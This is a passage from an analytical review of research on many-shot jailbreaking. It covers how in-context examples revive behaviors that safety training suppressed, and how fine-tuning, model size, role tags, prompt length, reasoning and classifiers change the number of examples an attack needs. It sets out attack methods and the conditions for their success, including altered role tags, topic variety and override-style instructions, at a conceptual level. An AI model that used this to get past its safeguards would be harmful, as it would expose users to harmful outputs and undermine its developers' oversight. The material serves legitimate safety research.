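Arora and colleagues cite earlier studies showing that examples can bring back what fine-tuning suppressed, including *In-Context Learning Can Re-learn Forbidden Tasks*, by Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2024). To start from a known prior, Arora and colleagues returned to their small networks, which they had trained on equal shares of text from five random processes. They fine-tuned each network on text from one process, then measured how well it learned each of the five from examples. The other four processes stand in for suppressed behaviors.

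The Bayesian formula gives separate estimates of each process's prior and ceiling. If supervised fine-tuning merely reweighted the five processes, it would change the priors but not the ceilings.

With a little fine-tuning, this is roughly what happened. Past a certain amount of training, the prior abruptly concentrated on the favored process, and larger networks needed more training to reach that point. With more fine-tuning, the ceilings of the four disfavored processes also fell. A network trained this heavily predicts the suppressed text less accurately even when the examples leave no doubt about which process produced them, so a longer prompt cannot fully restore the behavior.

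The ceilings began to fall after about the same amount of fine-tuning in networks of every size, but the prior shifted later in larger networks. The order of the two changes could therefore depend on network size, so a developer can't assume that training always affects the prior first.

An earlier experiment misleadingly suggested that fine-tuning has a more superficial effect on larger networks. Every network had trained for the same number of steps, so the smaller ones had not finished learning the original text, and their ceilings fell much faster during fine-tuning than the larger networks' did. When Arora and colleagues repeated the experiment with equal computation for each network (27 passes through the data for the three-layer network and 5 for the sixteen-layer one), most of the difference in the ceilings disappeared. Comparisons between real models of different sizes could easily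 contain the same error, because a smaller model may also be less fully trained.

Preference optimization did more damage than supervised fine-tuning, even with only a tenth as much data relative to pretraining. The researchers used direct preference optimization (DPO), with preferred text from the favored process and rejected text from one of the other four. DPO lowered the ceilings of all five processes, including the favored one.

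This is possible because DPO rewards only the difference between the two texts' probabilities, relative to where they started. Suppose both texts start with a probability of 40%. If training cuts the preferred text to 20% and the rejected one to 2%, the preferred text goes from equally likely to ten times as likely. This counts as a success under DPO, although the network is now half as likely to produce the preferred text.

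The fits also get worse with more training, so the fitted parameters are least reliable where the changes are largest. For the sixteen-layer network, the normalized error of the Bayesian formula rose from 0.029 after the least supervised fine-tuning to 0.113 after the most, and from 0.050 to 0.117 with DPO. For one twelve-layer network trained with DPO, all four formulas had an error of 0.27. Some of the increase may come from measuring the error relative to the average probability, which training has lowered. But the shape of the curves changed too, and when a formula no longer matches the curve, a change can easily show up in the wrong parameter.

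### Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning

Arora and colleagues also compared the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B and concluded that instruction tuning "merely modifies the prior over tasks and not task knowledge". The fitted prior on unsafe behavior was indeed lower in the instruct model, and with enough examples the weight on that behavior still approached its maximum. But their tables show that the other parameters also changed. For each trait, the table gives two fitted ceilings, one for people who have the trait and one for people who do not.

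| Test | k, base | k, instruct | Ceiling, base | Ceiling, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61 and 0.63 | 1.00 and 0.99 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.62 and 0.61 | 1.00 and 0.99 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.62 and 0.53 | 1.00 and 0.98 |
| HarmBench | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| CREAK (true or false) | 0.399 | 0.222 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| LogiQA (multiple choice) | 0.033 | 1.539 | 0.23 | 0.39 |

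On the trait questions, the efficiency coefficient k fell by more than half, but learning speed is k · ln(P+/P−), so it also depends on the ratio of P+ to P−. The tables do not give P−, the probability of the demonstrated answer under the default persona. If the two personas give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, P− is roughly one minus the ceiling. For psychopathy, this puts P+ and P− at about 0.62 and 0.38 in the base model, and 0.99 and 0.01 in the instruct model. Each example then multiplies the odds by about 1.08 in the base model and 1.34 in the instruct model. On this estimate, the instruct model learns almost four times as fast, even though its k is less than half as large.

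The ceilings follow a similar pattern. With many examples of psychopathic answers, the base model would give the matching answer only about 60% of the time, not much better than chance, while the instruct model would give it almost every time. Instruction tuning made the trait less likely at the start but made the model much better at following examples once it had enough of them. The instruct model could therefore be safer than its base version with a short prompt but less safe with a long one.

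The result on HarmBench is the reverse. There, k more than doubled, while the ceiling fell from 0.85 to 0.39. If P− were 1% in both models, the learning speed would have nearly doubled. The safety gain at long prompt lengths would then come entirely from the lower ceiling, but the researchers say the ceiling did not change.

That ceiling may be unreliable for three reasons. It is the probability of one fixed opening phrase, and an instruct model could comply just as often but start its answers differently. The prompts had to fit into about 8,000 tokens, so the ceiling may be extrapolated from a curve that had not yet leveled off. The formula also fit the instruct model's HarmBench curve only loosely.

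The LogiQA row shows how unstable k can be. Its k is 46 times as large in the instruct model as in the base model, but each example is very unlikely to be worth 46 times as many updates. The base model's ceiling of 0.23 is about what guessing would give on four-option questions, so its curve is nearly flat, and almost any value of k fits a flat curve.

The comparison supports a narrower claim, that instruction tuning lowered the prior on unsafe behavior but this alone did not keep examples from bringing the behavior back. Kim and colleagues also compared base and instruct versions, and found that the instruct model resisted harmful examples better but was more vulnerable after prompts full of harmless ones. If instruction tuning had only lowered the prior on a single misbehaving persona, harmless prompts should not have left the instruct model more vulnerable than the base model, because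 harmless exchanges should be evidence for the assistant persona.

### What happens to harmless examples

Post-training also affects how models learn from harmless examples, and the effect depends on what the examples are for. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) separates examples that bring out a skill or fact the model already has, as with a mathematics problem, from examples that give the model information it couldn't have known, such as how a particular person answers survey questions. The second use resembles a jailbreak in that the examples have to override what the model would otherwise have said.

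Researchers compared the base and instruct versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. On tasks where examples had to override the model's expectations, instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On tests of general ability, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning may create expectations too strong for examples to overcome, or may rely too heavily on tasks with a single right answer. They averaged their results over all prompt lengths, so we can't tell from the study whether the instruct models started out worse or learned more slowly.

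The same data show that comparing NLL before and after training can be misleading. One task was to predict a person's answers in the World Values Survey from up to 21 of that person's earlier answers. For Gemma, instruction tuning raised the average NLL of the correct answer from 1.50 to 4.10, but accuracy fell only from 42.1% to 40.4%. The instruct model was far too confident when it was wrong. An increase that large in the NLL of a harmful answer could look like strong suppression even if the model's behavior had barely changed. For Llama, the NLL rose only from 1.57 to 1.76, so the distortion varies greatly between models.

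Post-training doesn't have to make models worse at following examples. Sorensen and colleagues trained the same base models on sequences of examples from many different people and sources, so that each new answer depended on the ones before it. The resulting models usually followed examples as well as the base models did, and sometimes better. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how well models predict the values of a mathematical function from examples, using a Bayesian method called a Gaussian process as the standard of comparison. Both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning reduced the prediction error for every number of examples, bringing it closer to that standard.

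After supervised fine-tuning on smooth functions, the model tended to give less probability than the base model to the values of much rougher functions. Reinforcement learning helped about equally with both kinds. Training can therefore change how a model learns from examples when the training prompts contain examples, as they also did in Ackerman and Panickssery's work. How far the change extends beyond those prompts seems to depend on the training method.

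### When a suppressed view becomes hard to reach

Dierking and colleagues tracked the loss of a suppressed behavior, although they tried to bring it back with instructions instead of examples. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers, one for each side of a cultural difference such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to prefer one side, and at many points during training they instructed each model to answer according to the other.

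In supervised fine-tuning, the models began choosing the trained side on nearly all new questions early in the first pass through the data. They followed instructions to take the other side well at first, but less well as training continued. Reinforcement learning and DPO also produced both effects. With both methods, the models became even worse at following these instructions when the researchers weakened the penalty for moving away from the original model. This decline suggests that training changed more than the prior, because a clear instruction should otherwise have remained strong evidence for the other side.

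A model might fail to follow such an instruction because it can no longer tell which answer belongs to which side, or because it can tell but gives its usual answer anyway. To find out, the researchers also asked the models to identify the answer that expressed a given view. This ability declined at nearly the same rate as the ability to follow the instruction, and on most questions where a model failed to follow the instruction, it also failed to identify the right answer. By the end of training, Llama 3.1 did both tasks correctly on almost none of the questions.

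Measured this way, the model seemed to have lost its knowledge of the other side. But a few more training updates, on identification questions alone, restored both abilities to more than 90% on new questions, and the model largely kept its trained default. Some models that no longer picked the other side's answer from two options could still argue for that side in their own words, at least until they were trained further. Much of the knowledge had probably survived in a form that the original prompts could not elicit. Dierking and colleagues caution that the identification questions were worded much like the instructions, so some of the recovery may be transfer between similar prompts.

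## How the number varies with model size, family and behavior

A larger model can need fewer examples than a smaller one even if it starts out less likely to show the suppressed behavior. In the simplest Bayesian account, the crossover number is the initial log odds against the behavior divided by the learning speed, and model size can change both. If a larger model starts with twice the log odds against the behavior but learns three times as fast, it needs two thirds as many examples.

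### Larger models tend to learn faster

Anil and colleagues compared five Claude 2.0 models, which they label only from "tiny" to "huge". All five had gone through reinforcement learning. On many tasks the larger models had larger exponents and tended to need fewer examples to reach a given probability of a harmful answer. The researchers worried that larger models might therefore be even more vulnerable to many-shot jailbreaking.

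Their plot mainly covers NLLs of about 0.1 to 1, which are so low that they must come from one-word answers. These NLLs correspond to probabilities of about 90% to 37%, so the plot is good evidence about how quickly each model finishes adopting a behavior, but weaker evidence about how unlikely the behavior was at the start.

The same team also tested an older family with up to 52 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one formula described every size at once. With S for the number of parameters, it is

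NLL = C (1 + n/n_c)^(−a) + D (1 + S/S_c)^(−d)

The first term depends only on the number of examples and the second only on model size. The exponent a is the same for every model, and a larger model has a lower floor. A lower floor alone reduces the number of examples needed to reach a fixed threshold. In the earlier worked example, lowering the floor from 2 to 0 cut the number from about 410 to 32.

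For long answers, a lower floor may only mean that the larger model is better at predicting wording. Suppose two models are equally likely to insult the user, but the larger one predicts the exact wording of the insult better. It will reach any given NLL with fewer examples and look easier to jailbreak. Comparisons across sizes are more reliable with one-word answers or with the rate of harmful responses.

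The joint formula did not hold for the psychopathy questions, which do have one-word answers. Size may change the learning speed on those questions, as it did in the Claude 2.0 family, but the researchers did not determine why the formula failed.

Bigelow and colleagues saw a similar difference between two sizes of Llama 3.1. The 70-billion-parameter model began to match a persona after a few examples, while the models of 7 to 9 billion parameters often needed more. Bigelow and colleagues describe this as faster learning, but a weaker prior against the personas would also make the crossover happen after fewer examples. They don't compare the fitted priors of the two sizes. They ran all of these models with weights compressed to 4 bits each, which could affect small and large models differently.

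Larger models don't always benefit more from added examples. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) measured accuracy on ordinary tasks with up to eight examples, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and mistaken answers. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.53 with no examples to 0.87 with two, then fell to 0.55 with eight. Llama 3.3 70B started at 0.91, fell to 0.64 with two examples and recovered only to 0.78 with eight. These swings may partly reflect answer format, since a program has to extract each answer from the model's text before scoring it. They are a reason not to infer a learning speed from two or three short prompts.

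### Larger models may also start out more resistant

*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) provides the clearest recent evidence on starting probabilities, although it didn't use many-shot prompts. It tested twelve models on harmful requests, first in plain form and then wrapped in a jailbreak prompt. The table shows the share of wrapped requests that succeeded in two model families.

| Family | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
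|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 70.8% (0.5B) | 51.2% (7B) | 12.6% (72B) |
| Llama | 65.6% (1B) | 53.8% (3B) | 17.4% (70B) |

Larger models were much more resistant, and the models ranked in the same order on plain requests. Wrapping raised the success rate far more for small models, by 59 percentage points for the smallest Qwen model and 11 for the largest. But on the log-odds scale, its effect was nearly the same at every size, averaging 2.3 units for small models and 2.0 for large ones. Across the twelve models, wrapping multiplied the odds of success by between 5.7 and 18.1. The large models were safer mainly because requests were less likely to succeed on them even without wrapping.

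These figures allow a rough calculation of how the two effects of size could offset each other. The smallest Qwen model complied with about 12% of the plain requests and the largest with about 2%, or log odds of −2 and −4. If examples of misbehavior had to overcome these starting odds and both models learned at the same speed, the largest would need twice as many examples. It would need fewer than the smallest only if it learned more than twice as fast. Nobody has measured both starting odds and learning speed on the same models and requests, so it is unknown which effect is larger in current models.

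Older evidence on whether larger models resist jailbreaks better is mixed. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which models with more pretraining computation did worse on jailbreak benchmarks, and another in which larger models were modestly but not reliably more robust. Developers often give their larger models more safety training, which would make size itself look protective. Undertrained small models can also distort a comparison, as they did in the synthetic fine-tuning experiments.

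### The flipped-label study of 2023

Researchers had separated prior knowledge from learning speed before anyone applied the distinction to jailbreaks. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), by a team mostly at Google, gave models examples with reversed labels, such as a glowing film review labeled "negative". A model that relies on prior knowledge will still call good reviews positive, while one that follows the examples will reverse its answers and score below 50% against the true labels.

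The prompts had 16 examples of each label. When every label was flipped, the average accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the examples. Small models barely changed their answers. The researchers concluded that the ability to override prior knowledge appears as models get larger.

That conclusion is partly circular, because the researchers classed all the GPT-3 models as "small" for behaving like small models. Accuracy didn't fall clearly below 50% for any of them, even the one with 175 billion parameters. The comparison within Google's PaLM family is cleaner, because its versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters shared the same training data and procedure. Accuracy there also fell well below 50% only in larger models, to as low as 31%.

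Instruction tuning made PaLM better at learning from examples that didn't contradict its prior knowledge, but less likely to follow examples that did. When the researchers replaced the labels with meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar", the tuned 8-billion-parameter model scored 9.6 points higher than its untuned version. But the tuned models, called Flan-PaLM, didn't fall below chance on flipped labels at any size. The researchers concluded that tuning strengthens both learning from examples and the use of prior knowledge, but the latter more. In terms of shot curves, tuning lowered the prior odds on the flipped rule by more than faster learning could make up for within 32 examples.

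Because the prompt length was fixed, it is unclear whether Flan-PaLM had lost the ability to follow flipped labels or just needed more examples. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) suggests that it needed more examples, or at least that the ability is easy to restore. After fine-tuning on examples whose labels were arbitrary symbols, models of every size followed flipped labels much better than instruction-tuned models did, although the training data contained no flipped labels.

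The size threshold didn't hold either. In the sentiment task with swapped labels that Bigelow and colleagues used, Llama 3.1 8B learned the new labels within 128 examples, though it needed substantially more examples than it did to adopt a psychopathic persona. No developer had trained the model to refuse swapped labels, so resistance to examples can come entirely from ordinary knowledge of what words mean. A high crossover number is therefore evidence of safety training only if the base model's number is lower.

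### Different families at similar size

In 2023, Wei and colleagues tested few-shot prompts for harmful requests on three open models of nearly the same size. Llama-2 was the most resistant with five examples and Qwen was the most resistant with ten, while Vicuna was the least resistant in both cases. Vicuna is a fine-tuned Llama model, so most of the gap between it and Llama-2 probably comes from post-training.

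The families look more alike on trait questions. Bigelow and colleagues found S-shaped curves in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B for all five of their personas. But they chose behaviors that they expected models to adopt almost completely within 128 examples, so the study provides little evidence about how families differ on behaviors that are harder to bring back. They plot the crossover numbers but don't rank the three families.

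The curves are more regular in some model families than in others. In the fits by Arora and colleagues, the Bayesian formula's normalized error on trait questions was 0.015 to 0.024 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.075 to 0.095 for Gemma 7B. Even the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 had smaller errors than Gemma 7B. The Gemma models' shorter context windows may explain some of the difference, because they left the curves less room to level off at a high probability. Whatever the cause, a crossover number estimated for one of these Gemma models is less certain than one for a Llama model.

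### Different behaviors in the same model

Comparing behaviors within one model removes the differences between developers. In Claude 2.0, Anil and colleagues found similar exponents for all four kinds of malicious request. The lines on the logarithmic plot differed mainly in height. If the exponent measures learning speed, Claude 2.0 learned to answer requests about deception and violence at similar speeds but was less likely to answer some kinds of request before seeing any examples. The heights also depend on how long and how predictable the sample answers are, so they don't cleanly measure the model's prior tendency to answer.

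Llama 3.1 8B seems to learn narcissism slowly. Bigelow and colleagues found that its crossover came later for narcissism than for their other four personas, and that steering its activations slightly toward narcissism had less effect. They suggest that the narcissism questions carry a weaker signal, so each example adds less evidence for the persona. A lower prior alone would also delay the crossover, but it would not explain the weaker response to steering, because steering adds to the log odds whatever their starting value.

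The parameters that Arora and colleagues fitted to the same model support this explanation. In the instruct version, the efficiency coefficient k was less than half as large for narcissism as for psychopathy or Machiavellianism. By the earlier method of estimating learning speed, each narcissistic example multiplies the odds by about 1.13, compared with 1.34 for a psychopathic one, so overcoming the same prior odds would take about two and a half times as many examples of narcissism. In the base model, k was also about 30% lower for narcissism than for psychopathy, so part of the difference existed before post-training. A developer who saw only the later crossover could wrongly conclude that safety training had suppressed narcissism more deeply.

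The table lists the published numbers. Only rows with the same letter can be compared directly, because their questions, examples and measures are similar enough.

| Group | Model | Behavior | Measure | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claude 2.0 | Insults | Half of answers rude | About 8 |
| B | Claude 2.0 | Discrimination | Half of answers harmful | 64 to 128 |
| B | Claude 2.0 | Deception | Half of answers harmful | Just under 128 |
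| B | Claude 2.0 | Illegal or regulated goods | Half of answers harmful | 128 to 205 |
| B | Claude 2.0 | Violent or hateful content | Half of answers harmful | More than 205 |
| C | Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B | Psychopathic answers | Nearly all answers match | About 128 |
| D | Vicuna, Llama-2 (about 7B) | Harmful requests from AdvBench | Half of requests succeed | 5 to 10 |
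| D | Qwen (about 7B) | Harmful requests from AdvBench | Half of requests succeed | About 10 |
| D | GPT-4 | Harmful requests from AdvBench | Half of requests succeed | 10 to 15 |
| E | Llama 3.1 70B | Five personas | Persona's answer is the likelier one | A few |
| E | Llama 3.1 8B | Five personas | Persona's answer is the likelier one | Often more than for 70B; most for narcissism |
| E | Llama 3.1 8B | Swapped sentiment labels | New label is the likelier one | Substantially more than for personas |

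Comparisons between groups can be very misleading. GPT-4 needed 10 to 15 examples in group D, and Claude 2.0 needed about 128 for deception in group B. This doesn't establish that Anthropic's training was ten times as effective, because the examples in group D came from the same collection as the test requests, and different judges scored the answers in the two groups. In group C, where the two models faced the same test, both gave almost entirely psychopathic answers after about 128 examples. That result doesn't show which model's training was more effective either, because any differences seen with fewer examples have disappeared by the time every model is close to 100%.

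### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the number of examples needed depends on how much they write. Zaremba and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview. They gave the models mathematics problems along with text containing many examples that pushed them toward a particular wrong answer, such as 42 or the correct answer plus one. They instructed the models to ignore this text, and varied its length and the amount of computation the models spent on reasoning.

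In many cases the attack's success rate fell toward zero as the models reasoned more, although OpenAI had not trained them against these attacks. When the models reasoned very little, a small increase in reasoning sometimes made the attack more successful. The researchers relate this to earlier evidence that a model needs a minimum amount of computation to follow the attacker's intent.

Wrong arithmetic is a convenient test because it is clear whether the attack worked. Requests for help with misuse gave mixed results, and more reasoning didn't reduce the success rate of some other kinds of attack. Even human judges often disagreed about whether an answer to a misuse request broke the rules. Reasoning helps a model apply a clear rule, but can't settle what an ambiguous policy allows.

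A single crossover number therefore doesn't describe a reasoning model. The same model might show the suppressed behavior after 50 examples when it reasons briefly, but still not show it after 500 when it reasons at length. The usual NLL measurement also suits these models poorly, because it scores an answer placed directly after the question, without the reasoning that would normally come first. A researcher can instead average over many samples of reasoning, but each point on the curve then takes far more compute to measure.

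### What companies report about current models

Most of the shot curves that allow comparisons by size or family come from models released in 2023 and 2024. For the leading models of 2026, the main published safety results are failure rates and comparisons with earlier models. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra in its safety overview as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's testing, Anthropic describes the model's behavior in long conversations as in line with Opus 4.8's. A later Anthropic system card makes a similar comparison between Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.

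According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks written by OpenAI's automated attacker and on 3.77% of attacks hidden in material such as web pages and emails. These tests measure prompt injection, in which an attacker uses text to try to override the instructions of whoever runs the system, so they don't show how the model responds to a long list of examples.

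Newer models don't always resist examples better. Intelligibberish's *Ten Examples and Two Words Broke GPT-5.4's Safety* (2026) reports that a prompt with ten in-context examples succeeded about 60% of the time against GPT-5.4, while GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini had resisted it.

A failure rate measured at one prompt length doesn't show how quickly added examples raise it. Suppose two models each misbehave in 0.1% of cases when the prompt contains no examples. If each example doubles the first model's odds of misbehaving, it reaches even odds after 10 examples. If each example raises the second model's odds by only 7%, it takes about 100. A table of failure rates without examples would show the two models as equally safe. It also couldn't be used to predict what happens when the developer lengthens the context window, whereas a curve of failure rate against number of examples, with several points,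 allows at least a rough forecast.

Tests with long conversations can't replace many-shot tests, because the model writes the assistant turns itself. In the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI describes tests on mental health and related subjects in which a simulated user reacts to the model's replies. If the model answers well at the start, its good answers stay in the prompt as evidence for the assistant persona. In a many-shot prompt, every earlier answer attributed to the assistant is bad. A model could therefore do well for hundreds of turns with a simulated user and still follow the bad examples in a many-shot prompt.

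Developers could publish shot curves without printing any harmful text. To compare one release with the next, they would only need to plot results on the same trait questions at 0, 4, 16, 64 and 256 examples. Outside researchers can already make these plots for models with downloadable weights, where they can read every token's probability. For Claude, GPT and Gemini models, they depend largely on what each company's interface provides.

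### The model's own resistance and the protections around it

Outside testers face a further problem with commercial models, because a refusal may not come from the model. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it described new classifiers, separate AI systems that look for misuse and jailbreak attempts and stop the main model from responding. Anthropic says Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so they should have the same shot curve when given the same instructions and no classifiers. A tester can still get very different results from the two if their protections differ.

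A classifier can make a curve look flat without changing the model. If the model alone would comply 60% of the time after 200 examples, and a classifier blocks 99% of those responses, a tester sees a rate of 0.6%. The observed curve could even fall as the prompt gets longer, because a list of 200 harmful exchanges is easier to detect than a list of five. The rate for the model and classifier together is what matters for a user's safety, but it is almost useless for measuring how strongly post-training favors the assistant persona.

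Standing instructions are a middle case because they change the prompt but not the weights. Anthropic reports that the safety instructions on its chat site made Claude Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than it did through a developer interface without them. Such text can have a large effect. In tests of Claude 2.0 with 205 harmful examples, Anil and colleagues placed a warning before and after the prompt, and the share of harmful answers fell from 61% to 2%. Putting 20 examples of refusals at the start instead lowered it only to 54%.

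In a simple Bayesian account, 20 refusals should offset about 20 harmful examples if each carries equal evidence, so their small effect against 205 is unsurprising. The warning worked far better than its length would suggest. It may have indicated what kind of prompt this was, which would make the harmful examples much weaker evidence about how the assistant behaves. The same weights then have very different crossover numbers with and without the warning, and only the number without it is comparable with those in the table.

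## Whether the examples, the implied persona or the length does the work

In a standard many-shot experiment, each added example gives the model another instance of a pattern, more evidence about the assistant's character, and a few hundred more tokens. The shot curve rises if any of these matters, so researchers can't tell from the curve alone which one is responsible. To find out, they have to vary one while holding the others fixed.

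### Three explanations and their predictions

The narrow-pattern explanation is that the model learns from the examples how to answer one particular kind of question. The persona explanation is that the examples are evidence that the assistant in this conversation is a different character, who would also answer other questions differently. The length explanation is that safety behavior weakens in long prompts whatever they contain, perhaps because post-training included few long prompts.

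| Change to the prompt | Narrow pattern | Different persona | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples on another topic | Effect mostly disappears | Effect carries over if the examples suggest generally bad character | No difference |
| Harmless examples of the same total length | Effect disappears | Effect disappears or reverses | No difference |
| Same harmful examples plus neutral filler | Little change | Little change | More harmful answers |

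More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A model could treat the examples as evidence of a persona and also become less careful as the prompt gets longer.

### Length against content

Kim and colleagues tried to separate the effect of prompt length from that of the number of examples in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They filled prompts of about 128,000 tokens with 128 long examples, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones. The three success rates matched at equal prompt lengths rather than at equal numbers of examples, and rose sharply near 128,000 tokens. This suggests that length mattered more than the number of examples.

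Success typically peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, declined, and rose again near the maximum length. The number of examples mainly affected where the decline began. None of the three explanations, in its simple form, predicts this decline. Kim and colleagues relate it to earlier evidence that models use long inputs less effectively than short ones.

The harmful examples were then replaced with ordinary questions and answers, essays, or meaningless Latin-like text. In the Llama models, both the harmless examples and the meaningless text worked at least as well as the harmful examples. This is the strongest evidence for the length explanation, and the opposite of what the persona explanation predicts. But in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, harmful examples had more effect than harmless ones, so content still matters in at least one model when the prompt is long.

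The prompts also contained an instruction, which makes the results harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues compared a plain instruction to be helpful with two that told the model, in different ways, to set its restrictions aside. With the plain instruction, the models mostly resisted even harmful examples, although attacks succeeded somewhat more often near the maximum length. Kim and colleagues used one of the other two instructions in the experiments on content, so the filler was never the only influence on the model. The experiments show that the length of the filler changes how well such an instruction works, but not that a long harmless text is enough by itself to make the model misbehave.

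The instruction could also explain why the type of filler mattered so little. If the instruction already gives the model strong evidence that this assistant has no restrictions, harmful examples add little further evidence.

The success rates are also fairly coarse because they come from 50 requests, all of which the models refused when the prompt contained no examples. Each request counts for two percentage points, and at a true rate of 10%, the standard error from the choice of requests is about four points. Kim and colleagues repeated each test with five orderings of the examples, which shows the effect of order but doesn't reduce this error. The judge, GPT-4o, was about 96% accurate, so its mistakes could account for much of a success rate of a few percent.

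Kim and colleagues chose success rates over NLL because NLL can fall without a change in behavior, as it did over most of the range in Llama 3.1 8B. The uneven success rates therefore don't contradict the smooth NLL curves that Anil and colleagues found. Kim and colleagues also point out that NLL tends to fall in any longer context, so a falling curve doesn't prove that the content of the examples caused the fall. A more sensitive test would compare the NLL of the same harmful answer after harmful examples and after harmless ones of equal length. If only the harmful examples lowered it, length could not be the cause.

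### Whether examples carry over to other topics

Anil and colleagues kept the examples harmful but changed their topic. They gave Claude 2.0 requests about deception after examples from their other categories of malicious request, and the attack worked about as well as it did with examples of deception. It failed when every example came from the discrimination category. They saw the same pattern in most of the categories they tested, and in a separate replication on HarmBench they also found that variety in the examples' topics mattered.

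Length can't easily explain this, because if length were the cause, a long prompt about discrimination would weaken safety behavior as much as an equally long prompt on several topics.

A Bayesian model with narrow and broad personas predicts that examples on many topics will transfer to a new topic better than examples on one topic. Suppose a persona that answers only discriminatory requests has prior odds of 1 to 10,000 relative to the normal assistant, and one that answers every harmful request has prior odds of 1 to 1,000,000. Each example about discrimination doubles the odds of both. After 30 examples, the normal assistant has almost no weight left, but the narrow persona is still 100 times as likely as the broad one. A request about deception therefore succeeds only about 1% of the time, and more examples about discrimination won't help. If the examples cover many topics, they rule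 out the narrow persona, and after 30 of them the broad one is about 1,000 times as likely as the normal assistant.

The narrow-pattern explanation can also account for the result if the model imitates the examples most similar to the final question, because examples from several categories are more likely to include one similar to a request about deception. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to measure how similar the examples are to the question instead of relying on category labels.

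Kim and colleagues did not reproduce the benefit of variety. They compared prompts on each of six topics with prompts on mixed topics, and the mixed ones had no consistent advantage. They suggest that the source of the examples may matter, because they used public datasets while Anil and colleagues generated new examples with a helpful-only model. A simpler possible reason is that even replacing harmful examples with harmless ones made little difference in their setup, so changing the topic of the harmful examples was unlikely to have a large effect.

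### Altered role tags

If the persona explanation is right, the effect of the examples should depend on who appears to have written them. An exchange marked as the assistant's own is evidence about the assistant, but it may be evidence only about the user if a user quotes it. Two studies tested this by changing the role tags and found effects in opposite directions.

Anil and colleagues swapped the user and assistant tags, translated them into another language, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". In their tests with insults, these changes shifted the intercept of the NLL curve but barely affected its slope. If anything, the altered prompts worked better. The researchers suggest that unfamiliar formats may fall outside what safety training covers. Swapping the tags could also have this effect if the model has to write its final answer under the user's tag, a role that post-training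 never taught it to associate with good behavior.

They also examined a model's internal activations when unrelated words replaced the tags. As the conversation went on, the representations of these words came to resemble those of the real tags. A model can therefore infer which speaker is the assistant from the exchanges themselves.

Ackerman and Panickssery found that makeshift labels weakened the attack on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The table shows the share of answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate after the longest prompts, before the researchers applied any protective fine-tuning.

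| Test set | Real role tags | Makeshift labels |
|---|---|---|
| Insults | 4% | 27% |
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 56% | 99% |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 71% | 100% |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 79% | 100% |

The labels also made the NLL curve less steep for all three sets of harmful requests, but not for insults. Insults are the only behavior that both studies tested this way. In both, altered tags left the slope unchanged, but the results differ on whether insults became more or less likely overall.

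Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that their small model could not interpret the new labels. This fits the evidence that a model has to learn what unfamiliar tags mean, which a larger model may do better. But the labels also differed between the studies, since Ackerman and Panickssery generated theirs at random from a set of plausible ones, while two of the three changes in the other study used meaningful words. Testing both kinds of label on small and large models from one family would separate the effect of model size from that of the labels.

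The makeshift-label result also weakens the evidence that length explains the effect. Kim and colleagues marked their examples with "User:" and "Assistant:", apparently as plain text instead of the models' own tags. If harmful examples in that format have little effect on Llama 3.1 8B, it is not surprising that harmless filler did just as well. Harmful examples with the real tags could still have a much larger effect than filler of the same length.

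### From narrow examples to general misbehavior

If examples make the model switch to another persona it learned in pretraining, examples on one subject should also change its behavior on unrelated subjects.

Models can use examples to infer which character they are playing. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of fictional chatbots, each with a name and characteristic behavior. It then gave each model a conversation containing examples of one chatbot's behavior and asked the model for its own name and habits. The fine-tuned models identified the right chatbot more often than models that had not seen the descriptions. The examples showed only behavior, so the models had to combine them with what they had learned in training. The experiment did not test whether safety-trained models treat harmful examples the same way.

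In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. In late 2025, Afonin and colleagues reported that examples in a prompt can have the same effect without changing the model's weights. They attributed this to a conflict between safety and following the context, and showed that the effect grew when instructions gave the context priority.

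Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested what the prompt has to contain. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless financial advice, then asked it 64 mostly unrelated questions. In one version, the advice appeared as answers to users' questions, and the prompt ended with an open space for the next answer. In the other, the same advice appeared as excerpts from documents. They repeated the test with ten separate sets of examples, and again with reckless advice about extreme sports.

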